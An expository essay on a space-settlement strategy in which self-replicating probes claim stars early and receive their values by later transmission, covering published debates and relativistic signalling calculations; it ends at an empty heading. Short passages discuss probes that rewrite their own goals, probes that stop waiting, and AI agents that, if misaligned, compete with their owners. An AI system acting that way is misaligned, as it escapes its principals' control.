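# Launching Space Probes Early and Sending Their Values Later

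## What the plan is and what it is meant to solve

Launching probes early and sending their values later is a strategy for a civilization that becomes able to reach other stars before it knows what it wants to do with them. Robotic probes leave at once, take possession of distant star systems, and then wait. Meanwhile, the civilization works out its values and sends them to the probes by radio or laser.

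Suppose that one such craft leaves for a star 100 light-years away at half the speed of light, a trip of 200 years. The people at home spend the first 50 years debating how to use the star, then transmit their conclusion. The message takes 100 years to reach the star, so it gets there in year 150, 50 years before the craft. Because the message passes the craft on the way, either the craft must receive it in flight or the people at home must repeat it. If they had waited to finish the debate before launching, the craft would have arrived in year 250.

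If the argument instead lasts 500 years, the craft still reaches the star in year 200, but the message doesn't arrive until year 600. For 400 years, a capable machine sits next to an untouched star with no orders about what to do with it. Most of the hard questions about the plan concern that wait. The numbers are only illustrative. Very few published texts discuss exactly this plan, although many discuss its parts.

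A *seed* is a craft of this kind, sent to secure a star system or a whole galaxy. It must not develop the place further until instructions come. *Home* is the civilization, or the body acting for it, that launches the seeds and later instructs them. The *reflection period*, or T, is the time between the launch and the sending of the instructions. A seed in *dormancy* maintains itself and its claim and starts nothing new. *Premature action* is when a seed begins to build or spread before it has valid instructions.

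### The dilemma

Waiting reduces the number of galaxies that probes can reach, even if nobody else is out there. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies at the edge of reach keep moving out of range of anything launched from here, though each year's loss is a very small share of the total.

Waiting could lose much more if there are rivals, who might be alien. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-spreading technology as waves that move out from the galaxies where they start. With waves moving at a tenth of light speed, and none starting until 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if they arise more often than about once per million galaxies. The model doesn't estimate how often they actually arise, but nobody has visibly overrun our own galaxy, which suggests that such rivals are rare or absent nearby.

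Rivals from the same planet seem the more immediate worry. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a free-for-all in which people may keep whatever they can grab and defend. Everyone then has a reason to race, even if racing wastes much of the prize. The economist Robin Hanson called this outcome "burning the cosmic commons". In his argument, as *Space races* recounts it, settlers move in short hops over many generations, and competition favours those who put more and more of what they find into further settlement. Expansion by long jumps would involve few generations, so competition would have less opportunity to favour such settlers.

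An agreement to wait would deal with rivals from home, but it could be hard to reach. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists delaying decisions about space governance among the ways to keep options open. But *Space governance*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that serious delay can require an infeasible amount of agreement between countries, because companies want to pursue a growing industry and governments fear an adversary's dominance in space. These incentives already exist today, and they seem unlikely to weaken once whole stars are at stake.

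The usual argument against settling space at once is that people have often been wrong about morality. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of thinking before settling, points out that if people had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago it would have been segregation, and today it might be factory farming. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* similarly argues that whoever reaches space first will probably be badly wrong about something important.

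The mistake might not look like cruelty. *For A Deep Reflection* gives an example from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold. If a trillion minds each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, their world is worth plus one trillion under totalism and minus one trillion under the critical-level view. A settler who acted on the wrong theory could use a galaxy's worth of matter to create something worse than an empty galaxy.

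Such errors are frightening because they could lead to *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can any longer change some feature of the future, such as its governing values. A colony thousands of light-years away, with its own industry and defences, may be impossible to correct. Precautions can also cause lock-in. Forethought proposes putting an AI overseer on every departing probe, and acknowledges that this would itself be a lock-in event. It wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the overseer's rules, but recognises that making updates too hard would block moral progress and making them too easy would invite tampering. The same problem applies to seeds that wait for instructions.

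The best-known proposal for avoiding such mistakes is the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity refrains from irreversible acts while it works out what to value. Its main proponents, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, would begin it once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level because, they argue, a species no longer in immediate danger can take its time.

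Nobody knows how long the reflection would take. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, lists several suggestions: centuries or more from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI will shorten the process, since AI-assisted thinking might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

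The longer reflection takes, the more time launching early gains. If reflection takes five years, launching first gains five years, and hardly anyone would run a serious risk for that. If it takes a million, a probe flying at half light speed could reach the far edge of the Milky Way, some 75,000 light-years away, in 150,000 years and then wait there more than 900,000 years for its values. A longer reflection also leaves more time for the dormant probe to go wrong.

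Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have criticised the long reflection itself. According to the EA Forum entry, they object that nearly eliminating existential risk would already require large irreversible decisions, including some about space colonization, that the reflection was supposed to settle. Sending seeds is one way to live with this objection. If an irreversible step has to come early, the plan is meant to keep it small by having the home civilization take the resources now and decide later what they are for. A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* makes a similar point, favouring reflection in parallel with expansion but not reflection that greatly delays it.

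### Three grades of seed

Nobody could build a separate craft for every star in the galaxy, so most versions of the plan rely at some point on machines that copy themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of such machines, and self-copying spacecraft are named after him. Darling's encyclopedia entry *von Neumann probe* describes how one would work. The probe reaches a neighbouring system, mines asteroids or similar bodies, builds several copies of itself, engines included, and launches them toward the next stars, where they do the same. Thirty-seven doublings would turn one machine into about 137 billion, on the order of the number of stars in the Milky Way.

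A civilization that only wanted to explore the nearest stars would not need self-copying probes. In a 1980 paper that Darling summarises, Francisco Valdes and Robert Freitas compared self-copying probes with non-copying ones. They found self-copying probes superior for searches of more than a thousand stars out to distances beyond 100 light-years, and the preferred method for programmes that involve more than a million stars and last more than a million years.

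Darling also points out in the entry that a von Neumann probe is a universal machine, so its makers can keep reprogramming it from a distance as they learn more. Darling has technical improvements in mind, such as better sensors or faster engines for the next generation. The plan depends on the same ability, but would use it to send the probes their values.

Whether anyone can build such a machine is still disputed. The engineer Alex Ellery argued in 2022 that self-replicating probes are imminent. *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), a post on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, is more doubtful. Living things copy themselves easily because they tolerate errors, slowness and the failure of most offspring, while a probe has to build a specified device to specified tolerances within decades. If engineers relaxed those requirements, they would in effect be releasing a new form of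 life whose development they could no longer predict. This would ruin a plan that depends on probes waiting, because if their descendants vary, the ones that don't wait will spread.

But not every seed has to do all this. Seeds can be sorted into three grades by how much they do before any instructions reach them.

A *marker seed* observes the system and marks a claim. The most similar published idea is the Bracewell probe, which *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, describes as a probe for monitoring or communicating. A marker can be small, and small probes need less fuel and fly faster. But it has to keep working with only the parts it brought, signals from home must be very powerful because its antenna is small, and its claim is only as strong as other people's willingness to respect it.

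An *outpost seed* uses local material to build a large receiver and defences, and then stops expanding. It has to maintain both for as long as the reflection lasts. Maintenance may not need full self-replication, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls a strong and dangerous requirement. The paper argues that partial replication, local repair, scavenging and modular spares would be enough for a lasting presence among the stars. The mature bases it describes also launch new probes from time to time, which an outpost seed would not do.

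A *factory seed* builds industry and sends copies of itself to other stars, but it creates no people, digital minds or society. When the instructions arrive, the mines and power stations are ready, and so is the capacity to do almost anything else with the star system.

Published classifications divide probes differently. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) describes the work of Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter, whose "Philosopher" probes explore without a fixed end, use local resources and may build further probes. These resemble factory seeds in physical ability. But Hein and Baxter also consider giving a probe a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its stated goals, once it has proved that the change would benefit the mission. This would be close to the worst possible design for a seed, because the plan depends on the seed's goals staying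 fixed until a transmission from home changes them. Hein and Baxter also have a "Founder" class. The passage that Centauri Dreams quotes gives its classic use as the seedship, which carries frozen embryos or stored genetic data and raises colonists at its destination. A factory seed does much of the same preparatory work but stops before anyone is born.

Almost every argument about the plan leads to different conclusions for different grades of probe. Opening a mine on an asteroid would be premature for a marker but is routine work for a factory. Markers save the least time, because all the building remains to be done when the message arrives. Factories save the most, but by then they may have taken apart asteroids and moons that would have been left alone after reflection, and an error in one factory can pass to all its copies. An argument that home should send markers is therefore not enough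 to justify sending factories.

### What the plan needs

For any grade, four things have to be true when the time comes to use the star.

1. The message arrives. Home has to survive, reach a conclusion and transmit it strongly enough for the seed to pick up. For the most distant galaxies timing matters too, because cosmic expansion can carry a seed out of range of a signal that leaves too late.
2. The seed recognises the message. It has to tell real instructions from noise, from a rival's forgery, and from the orders of some faction that has seized the transmitter. After ten thousand years home's languages, computers and institutions may bear no resemblance to those that the designers knew.
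3. The seed has waited. It has kept itself working all this time without drifting into some use of the system that home never approved.
4. The claim has held. No rival has taken the system in the meantime. This is far easier under *defence dominance*, the condition in which holding a star system is much easier than conquering it. If attack is easier than defence, early seeds may do no more than prepare the ground for whoever comes next.

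Failure at any one of these would defeat the plan's purpose. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all four would hold about two times in three. But the chances aren't independent. A seed that requires very strict proof of origin is hard to fool but may also reject the real message. Heavier defences protect the claim but also make a seed that has gone wrong harder to stop.

A valid message may never come, because home has died out or never agreed on anything. Each seed therefore needs a *default rule* for what to do in that case. It might stay dormant for good, shut itself down, or, after some very long time, begin to settle the system according to the best values known at launch. Home has to choose the rule before the seeds leave, when it has barely begun to reflect on its values.

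## The published arguments for launching first and deciding later

The idea of sending a machine to another star and giving it orders after launch is much older than its connection with moral uncertainty. Its early proponents wanted to save weight or keep an old machine up to date. Darling traces the self-copying probe to a 1979 book by Chris Boyce, who credited a 1974 chapter by Michael Arbib. The physicist Frank Tipler made the best-known use of the concept when he argued that intelligent aliens don't exist, because if they did, their probes would already be here.

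Tipler (1981), in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, considered a probe that would make colonists at its destination by synthesising a human egg cell. If the genetic information took up too much of the probe's memory, its senders could transmit it by microwave when the probe was ready to use it, or once the probe had built more storage. He gave a similar answer to the objection that a probe would be out of date when it arrived. He argued that a machine that can build anything never becomes obsolete in the sense that matters, because it can build the newest devices when it gets there. His main point was that once such a machine is in a star system, everything in that system is available to whoever controls the machine.

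His cheapest version used a chemical rocket flying at 0.03% of the speed of light. It would carry the plans for much faster probes and build them at the first star. He estimated that it would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme, and that its senders would wait ten thousand years or more for news. At that speed the nearest star is some 14,000 years away, so they would have a long time to reconsider what the probe should do.

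All this assumes that the home civilization keeps control of its probes. Tipler later argued in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that losing control is no special reason to hold back, but he did not argue that control would last. His reasons were that nobody can predict what aliens would do with a radio message either, and that our biological descendants will also turn into something we can't foresee. He saw intelligent probes as our "mind children". This may satisfy someone who wants expansion whatever comes of it, but it doesn't help a civilization that launches seeds because it cares how its descendants use the stars.

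Tipler also thought that the speed of light rules out any galaxy-wide government able to restrain expansion. Seeds require less control than that, because they only have to stay still until a message arrives and then carry it out. But their senders could not quickly correct them if they failed to do so.

Later writers discuss transmitting other things. Centauri Dreams' *Dreaming of von Neumann* (2008) presents George Dvorsky's suggestion that probes go first and build receivers, and that uploaded people (minds copied from particular brains and run on computers) follow as signals. Hein and Baxter consider transmitting a better AI to a probe that has already left, and Centauri Dreams quotes their remark that operators already update the software on spacecraft. They also imagine an AI that travels to a star as a signal, makes its observations and returns the same way.

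A participant in an online discussion of why the sky looks empty took the division between craft and message much further, suggesting a single "nanoseed" fired at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, with its instructions following by laser. Even after crossing the galaxy, the seed would be only about a century behind light. He didn't know how to slow it down on arrival, and another participant expected gas and dust to destroy it on the way.

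*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a factory design with something close to a seed's restraint. Its builders hold no plans for what they will make, and one central computer broadcasts instructions to many of them as they work. This is meant to keep the builders simple, but it also prevents them from starting work on their own, because they don't know what to build. A seed could only partly copy this design. People at home can't guide a seed step by step when each reply takes years, so it needs its own plans for repairs and for its receiver. An outpost would need more plans than a marker, and a factory seed would need nearly all of them.

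### Competing now and deciding later

The moral version of the idea grew out of a debate about AI. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for separating competition from deliberation, the process by which people work out who they want to be and what they really believe. He feared that faster competition, much of it between AI systems, would derail this process. Competition rewards people for becoming whatever wins, for handing decisions to the first available AI and for adopting ideas that spread well.

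Christiano proposed letting two rivals keep competing while preventing the competition from affecting the conclusions they reach. They could instead agree to stop competing while they think, but he thought this too uncertain to rely on, because they would have to halt all fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an edge later. Under his proposal, each rival has an AI compete on their behalf. The AI earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe, while the owner thinks in peace and later tells it how to use what it has gained. This works only if the AI is aligned. Otherwise, the best way to compete is to build systems whose own goal is to compete, and those systems end up competing with their owner too.

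Seeds use the same arrangement over light-years, with the seed holding the assets while the owner decides what they want. They also raise the same worry about the owner. Christiano himself found it scary to remove competition, because it acts as a check on bad thinking. Wei Dai, who has written for years about how people might reason well in the far future, took the worry further. He said our standards of argument came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread because other societies were conquering, being conquered or trying to keep up. Without that pressure, he argued, those standards might drift as clothing fashions do.

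Dai guessed that people would lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed that they would lose about 10 per cent through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through mistakes that are harder to avoid. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai replied that he could already see severe backsliding, though he granted that evidence of permanence is hard to find. These are only guesses, but the disagreement matters for a long reflection period because a home civilization whose stars are safe could reason badly for a thousand years without any loss that would alert it to the problem.

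### Finnveden's four options

The researcher Lukas Finnveden then asked Christiano how this would work in space. In a race to claim the stars, some ships would travel too far apart to ever exchange messages again, which would make it hard for humanity to deliberate together. Finnveden saw four ways for things to turn out well.

People could pause to finish deliberating and bargaining before they colonise space. Alternatively, they could equip every ship to work out for itself what to do with its share, or they could send the ships ahead to compete and send instructions once the deliberation on Earth is over.

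The option of sending instructions later is a simple version of the plan. Finnveden suggested that cryptography might make the ships follow only instructions signed with the right code, which their owners would withhold until they had finished bargaining. But the other parties might be unable to verify how a ship would react to any particular message. For example, a country could promise that its ships would wait for a joint decision but secretly build them to respond to a private signal. Finnveden therefore thought the scheme might not work without significant coordination beforehand.

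The plan is less appealing as a substitute for agreement because rivals who can't agree on how to use the stars would still have to agree on how to build and inspect the ships. This may well be easier, since engineers can check hardware in a way that nobody can check a theory of the good, but the rivals would have to agree before the first launch, when the pressure to race is strongest.

Finnveden assumed defence dominance for all four options. Without it, wars could destroy the resources under deliberation. Christiano agreed that this was perhaps the most likely single reason humanity would have to settle everything in advance. He gave even more weight to the general value of keeping options open, given that waiting a year or two would lose so little.

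### Sending the deliberators instead

Giving each ship the means to decide for itself is the main alternative to seeds, because it needs no later message. Finnveden described three versions, each more ambitious than the last.

In the simplest version, a few leaders or owners upload their brains, or supply very good predictive models of them, and each ship carries the copies. The hope is that the copies will decide well without consulting the rest of humanity. A larger version adds everyone those leaders might want to deliberate with. In the most ambitious version, the minds on board try to work out what bargain people on Earth would have struck, and each ship carries out that bargain separately.

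Finnveden thought this last result might come about by itself through acausal trade, a kind of cooperation in which parties who can't communicate each do their part because they can predict that the others will do theirs. If it didn't, a large coalition could commit before launch to the outcome of a specified process of deliberation that it had no time to run on Earth.

The minds might not take up much room. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler estimated that a 100-gram payload could store about 10²⁴ bits if every atom were used. He allowed 10²⁰ bits for one simulated person and their environment, so the payload could hold a city of 10,000. The simulation could run at any speed. Tipler wanted to run it slowly, so that a trip of several years would feel like hours or days, but a crew that needed time to deliberate would want to run it fast. His probe flies at 90 per cent of light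 speed and reaches the nearest star in just under five years, or about two years by its own clock. At a million times human speed, a figure that Christiano used for mature technology, the passengers would have two million years to think. However, Tipler's estimate covers only storage, and powering 10,000 minds at that speed on a 100-gram craft is a separate problem.

In a short forum post, Andrew Kao suggested that human passengers could hold the long reflection on board, since they may spend thousands or even billions of years in transit and could restructure their society as they saw fit. If they concluded that colonising space was wrong, they could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves.

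Turning back is hard. In Tipler's laser-sail design, the laser stays at home, so the craft has no engine to reverse course. People on such a ship would be unlikely to judge the question impartially, because one answer would mean their own deaths. Uploaded minds would have the same interest in continuing.

Putting minds on board avoids two of the plan's weak points, because nothing has to stay dormant for thousands of years and there is no message to forge. But the people at home have to choose at launch who will decide, and the minds on thousands of ships may each reach a different conclusion. If they are wrong about something, there may be nobody left with the authority to correct them.

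### Christiano's answer

Christiano said he was basically optimistic about all four options. He expected deliberation to be very fast compared with travel. It might not finish before the end of the universe, but he thought people could get far enough to make clear agreements about space, or to reach a "grand compromise" that let them keep deliberating separately. He also thought people could easily buy a slice of every ship, or otherwise make sure they were represented, and put a delegate they trusted on board. The delegate might be a copy of the same emulated mind they would have used at home. Some delegates would share control of a ship, and others would only advise whoever controlled it.

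His comments on sending instructions later are brief and hard to interpret because, taken literally, they contradict each other. He called it "fairly likely" that ships will travel slowly enough for people at home to deliberate and then beam instructions to them. In the next sentence he wrote, "I think this is pretty unlikely", and added that "if everything else fails it would probably be reasonably painless".

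The most natural reading is that Christiano thought the scheme would probably be possible but that people would probably not end up using it. The rest of the conversation supports this. Finnveden took him to mean that such schemes were unlikely to happen, and inferred that he must expect a worldwide pause before serious colonisation. Christiano replied that he did expect strong global coordination first, and he didn't object to Finnveden's description of his view. He treated the plan as a tolerable fallback, so it would be wrong to cite him either as advocating it or as saying that it can't work.

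He saw a compromised home as the main obstacle. If an enemy takes control of the people at home, their descendants abroad become vulnerable too. Home might also go wrong without an enemy, but compromise worried him more because it can happen at home or abroad.

Suppose, for illustration, that hostile groups have a 10 per cent chance of capturing home during the reflection period and a separate 5 per cent chance of capturing any given ship. A ship with its own decision-makers faces only the 5 per cent risk. A seed that waits for home's orders is lost if either capture succeeds, so its risk is about 14.5 per cent. Worse, whoever captured home would get all the seeds at once, whereas ships that decide for themselves would mostly be captured one at a time.

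### Outposts with nobody in them

In 2026 Jordan Stone reached a similar arrangement from a different starting point, a worry about disasters that could destroy a civilization spread across a whole galaxy. One candidate is vacuum decay, in which a very energetic experiment would tip space into a more stable state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether such disasters are possible. Stone's estimate of the probability that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent.

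If such catastrophes are possible, each newly settled star adds another set of people who might cause one. Stone argues that catastrophe becomes inevitable when actors in space are powerful, numerous and free to diverge from one another, and that removing any one of these features would reduce the danger. One way to limit the number of actors is to expand only by sending robots to harvest energy and materials, perhaps for some later project, so that no independent powerful actor exists outside the home system.

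An outpost of this kind is nearly a factory seed. Stone's argument gives the home civilization a reason to keep such outposts empty that doesn't depend on doubt about values, because even a civilization certain of its ethics might not want a hundred billion independent societies, each able to run the fatal experiment. The argument also assumes that the machines never become independent actors. A robot that can harvest a star's energy already has the power that Stone fears, and only its restraint keeps it from being a danger.

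Stone discusses updates under a separate heading, as a way to prevent divergence. Every new system would behave in the same predictable way, and the AIs in charge would receive updates from a central location about newly discovered dangers or advances in moral theory. He notes that the centre would be a dangerous single point of failure. He also wants enough independent colonies for civilization to survive a local catastrophe, and empty outposts don't count toward that number. If the home civilization is destroyed, the seeds can only follow their default rule.

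Stone expects any plan drawn up today to be very bad and thinks a superintelligent AI would replace it. He also points out that reflection could change the goal itself. People once expected to use Antarctica for minerals and territory, but later decided they preferred it as a place for wildlife and science. If people changed their minds about other stars in a similar way, it would be too late to save anything that factory seeds had already taken apart.

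### Whether fast thinking makes seeds unnecessary

The most serious objection to the plan in these exchanges comes from Christiano's remark about speed. If minds on computers can think a million times faster than people, they can finish a million years of reflection in one year, so sending seeds first saves at most a year. He roughly estimates that each year of delay loses only a billionth of the value at stake.

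He added that nobody really leaves the solar system before the technology is very mature, because later and faster ships would overtake them. This argument no longer applies once probes fly just below the speed of light, because later probes can't overtake them. A participant in another online discussion guessed that people will learn to build such probes before they solve the philosophical problem of what to do with the cosmos. If so, there will be a period when launching early brings a lasting advantage and the philosophical problem is still unsolved.

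Finnveden replied that deliberation would be much slower if biological humans were a crucial part of it, perhaps so slow that people would do better to start colonising at full speed in the meantime. He also asked why launching should take long once a civilisation had mature technology, even if the journeys lasted millennia.

Christiano accepted that deliberation by biological humans would have to happen late. He imagined ten years or more for it, perhaps a generation, and conceded that even this might not be realistic. His best guess was that faster negotiations would first produce agreements to protect people from a huge competitive loss. Many people would then take years or decades to decide what to do with their share of space, while still living on Earth as biological humans. He didn't think this guess was especially likely to be right.

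Seeds could still be useful if this guess is right, because the slow deciders need a way to keep their share while they think. If everyone respects the agreements, a legal title is enough and the star can stay empty. But if they don't fully trust one another, a seed at the star protects their share better than a promise, although they would still have to solve Finnveden's problem of verifying what each other's seeds will do.

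The strength of his reply depends on why the humans have to be biological. If the only reason is that nobody has made uploading work, the delay may be short, and a pause of a few years would do nearly as well as seeds. But people may refuse to let fast copies of themselves settle the matter, because they think a copy that has lived a million years in a machine no longer speaks for them. Reflection would then move at the pace of human lives and politics, and better computers would not shorten it much.

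## When a message overtakes a probe

A signal sent years after a probe's launch will still catch up with it, because light travels faster than any coasting craft. The probe gets its instructions on the way if the signal reaches it before it arrives at its destination star, and otherwise has to wait for them there.

Suppose a seed leaves at speed βc, where c is the speed of light and β is a fraction between 0 and 1. After t years it has covered a distance of βct. Home sends the instructions T years after the launch, so by year t the signal has covered c(t − T). The two distances are equal when

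t = T / (1 − β)

and at that moment the seed's distance from home is

d = βcT / (1 − β).

This second quantity is the *catch-up distance*. The formulas assume that the seed reaches full speed immediately and that space isn't expanding, which is accurate enough for our galaxy and its neighbours.

| Seed's speed | Instructions sent after 10 years | Instructions sent after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
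| 0.5c | year 20, at 10 light-years | year 2,000, at 1,000 light-years |
| 0.9c | year 100, at 90 light-years | year 10,000, at 9,000 light-years |
| 0.99c | year 1,000, at 990 light-years | year 100,000, at 99,000 light-years |
| 0.999c | year 10,000, at 9,990 light-years | year 1,000,000, at 999,000 light-years |

The distances grow so quickly because light gains on a fast seed very slowly. After ten years at 0.99c, the seed has a lead of 9.9 light-years. A signal sent then closes that gap by a hundredth of a light-year per year, so it needs another 990 years to catch up.

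With a reflection period of 1,000 years, a seed flying at 0.99c to the far edge of the Milky Way, 75,000 light-years away, arrives before its instructions do. Seeds sent to stars in our galaxy at this speed therefore have to wait after landing. A seed bound for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, receives its instructions with 96 per cent of its journey still ahead, and seeds sent to other large galaxies can also receive theirs in flight.

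### How long a seed waits

A seed reaches a star at distance D in year D/(βc), and the signal gets there in year T + D/c. Subtracting one from the other gives the wait after arrival:

wait = T − D(1 − β)/(βc)

The term after the minus sign is how many more years the seed takes than light to reach its star. If this term is larger than T, the signal overtakes the seed in flight and the seed does not have to wait. The term is never negative, so no seed waits longer than T, however far away its star is.

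The most distant seeds wait the least time for the message, which helps the plan. The message takes longest to reach them, but they also take longest to arrive, and the message gains on them throughout the trip. With T at 1,000 years and a speed of 0.99c, a seed waits 990 years at a star 1,000 light-years away and only 242 years at the far edge of the galaxy.

A slower seed spends less time waiting for its instructions. At half the speed of light, the seed sent to the star 1,000 light-years away would arrive at the same time as its instructions. The senders could choose each seed's speed so that this happens at every star, but they would give up the period when a seed holds its star before anyone knows what to do with it.

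The bound holds only if the seed picks up the first transmission. If the seed can listen only after landing, home must still be transmitting D(1 − β)/(βc) years after launch. For a probe travelling to Andromeda at 0.99c, that is about 25,000 years, even if home finished reflecting after 1,000 years.

### Questions, answers and stretched signals

A seed in flight might run into a problem that its designers didn't foresee and send a question home. If it does so t years after launch, the question arrives in year t(1 + β). Suppose home answers at once. By the overtaking formula, the answer reaches the seed in year

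t(1 + β)/(1 − β).

At half light speed the factor is 3, at 0.9c it is 19, at 0.99c it is 199 and at 0.999c it is 1,999. A seed at 0.99c that sends a question one year after launch gets its answer in year 199. If it sends one after a century, the answer comes in year 19,900. On the roughly 75,800-year trip to the far edge of the galaxy, the answer to any question sent after year 381 comes after the seed has arrived. The seed can therefore get help from home with problems in the first few years, but has to handle later ones alone.

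The Doppler effect stretches the signal by the square root of the same factor. A seed moving away at 0.99c receives each wave at 14.1 times its original length. Laser light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre, in the near infrared, arrives at 14 micrometres, which requires a different kind of detector. A message that takes an hour to send takes 14 hours to receive. Each photon arrives with a fourteenth of its original energy, and photons arrive at a fourteenth of the rate, so the received power drops by a factor of 199. Nearly all of this stretching disappears once the seed has braked at its star.

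The factor of 14.1 also applies to the seed's age. When instructions sent after 1,000 years overtake a seed travelling at 0.99c, 100,000 years have passed at home and about 14,100 on board. The seed's parts wear out according to the time on board. The limit of T covers only the time after landing. Including the flight, a seed at this speed may have to run without instructions for up to 14 times the reflection period by its own clock.

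### A craft that never stops accelerating

A message cannot always catch a probe that left before it. A probe that accelerates forever at 1 g, the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface, gets closer and closer to the speed of light. It keeps falling further behind a light signal that left with it, but the formulas in the online *Relativistic rocket calculator* show that the total lag never exceeds c/g, which is about 0.97 years. A signal sent more than 0.97 years after launch therefore never reaches the probe. The Physics FAQ describes the same effect from on board, where a horizon forms at a fixed distance behind the rocket, just under a light-year at 1 g, and nothing sent from beyond it can reach the rocket.

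IFLScience's *The devastating communication problem facing light speed travel* reports on an analysis by David Messerschmitt and three colleagues of communication with such a ship. If seeds flew this way, the plan would have a serious problem, because even a two-year debate would be too long.

A probe can't carry enough fuel to accelerate forever. Even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into a beam of light would need a starting mass about 30,000 times its final mass to sustain 1 g for ten years by its own clock. Real craft stop accelerating and coast, and light then gains on them at a steady rate. Suppose a seed accelerates at 1 g until it reaches 0.99c, which takes 6.8 years by clocks at home. Instructions sent ten years after launch overtake it in year 917, rather than in year 1,000 as they would if it had travelled at 0.99c from the start.

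A seed also has to stop at its destination. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, studied a rocket that accelerates at 1 g and then brakes at the same rate. Where the expansion of space is negligible, messages sent from home in roughly the first two years reach the rocket during its journey, and later ones arrive after it does. A long journey of this kind takes only about two years more than light takes, so the seed would wait about T minus two years at almost any destination in the galaxy.

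### Making the signal strong enough

Geometry guarantees that the signal passes the seed. Whether the seed can read it depends on power and distance. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, gives the standard formula for the received power:

P_r = P_t A_t A_r / (λ²r²)

Here P_t is the transmitted power, A_t and A_r are the areas of the sending and receiving mirrors, λ is the wavelength and r is the distance. The formula describes an ideal case, with no absorption on the way and no losses in the equipment.

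A one-gigawatt laser, which would use the output of a large power station, could send a message at a wavelength of 1 micrometre, with a 10-metre mirror at each end. At 1,000 light-years, the receiver would collect 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts, or about 350,000 photons a second at 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each. Andromeda is 2,500 times further away, so the signal there would be 6.25 million times weaker, or about one photon every 18 seconds.

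A single photon can convey many bits through its arrival time. If sender and receiver divide time into 1,024 slots and the photon arrives in one of them, its timing alone conveys ten bits. Laboratory experiments have achieved 10 to 20 bits per photon, according to Bailer-Jones, and *Interstellar Communication. VIII. Hard limits on the number of bits per photon* (2018) puts the ultimate limit at this wavelength at about 49. Clever coding can therefore improve the link by a factor of ten or so, and any further gain requires more photons. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) holds instead that the bit rate can't be much higher than the photon rate, because a photon is either there or not, but that is true only of simple on-off signalling.

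At ten bits per photon, the gigawatt laser delivers about 3.5 million bits a second at 1,000 light-years and about two megabytes a year at Andromeda. Two megabytes is enough for a few long books, so it could hold a legal code or a statement of moral principles, but not a mind. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, take 100 terabytes as a reasonable figure for the connections in a human brain. Sending that much would take about seven years at 1,000 light-years and 46 million years at Andromeda. This laser is therefore good enough for the nearer galaxies if reflection ends with a text, but sending a set of trusted minds that have to run on site would require a far more powerful transmitter.

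The Sun adds noise because, from the seed, it appears right beside the transmitter. Seen from within the beam, the laser looks about 390 times fainter than the Sun, but the Sun spreads its light over the whole spectrum, so through a filter one nanometre wide the laser would look nearly five times brighter than the Sun. This ratio is the same at every distance, but losses to dust are not. *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes* (2017) includes a loss to interstellar dust that varies with wavelength and distance. A signal that had to cross much of the galactic disc could lose a large part of its photons.

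A civilization that launches seeds may already have a much better transmitter, because the laser that pushes the seeds could also send their instructions. Bailer-Jones explains that pushing even a ten-gram sail to 8.5 per cent of light speed would take something like a 100-gigawatt laser and a telescope array about a kilometre across. The strongest long-running lasers today produce about a megawatt. Compared with the gigawatt laser and its 10-metre mirror, the launcher would put a million times more photons on the target, or about 55,000 a second at Andromeda. Transmitting the brain-sized file would then take 46 years.

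This extra strength matters most for seeds in flight, which can hardly carry a 10-metre mirror. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a seed folded to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts, because a smaller target hits less dust. If the seed travels at 0.99c, instructions sent 1,000 years after launch overtake it 99,000 light-years away. There it would catch about one photon every four days from the gigawatt laser, but three a second from the launching laser, enough to receive over 100 megabytes in one year by its own clock.

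A probe bound for a distant galaxy should listen as soon as the signal overtakes it, while it is still close to home by intergalactic standards. Aiming the signal is difficult because a beam from a kilometre-wide array spreads by only about a billionth of a radian, and the senders would have to know the probe's direction to that precision after 100,000 years of flight.

Aiming at a star is easier, but home still has to aim at where the star will be when the message arrives. The beam from the 10-metre mirror is on the order of ten Earth–Sun distances wide when it reaches a star 1,000 light-years away. A star that drifts sideways at 20 kilometres a second moves about 4,000 Earth–Sun distances while the message is on its way.

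### Receivers, relays and couriers

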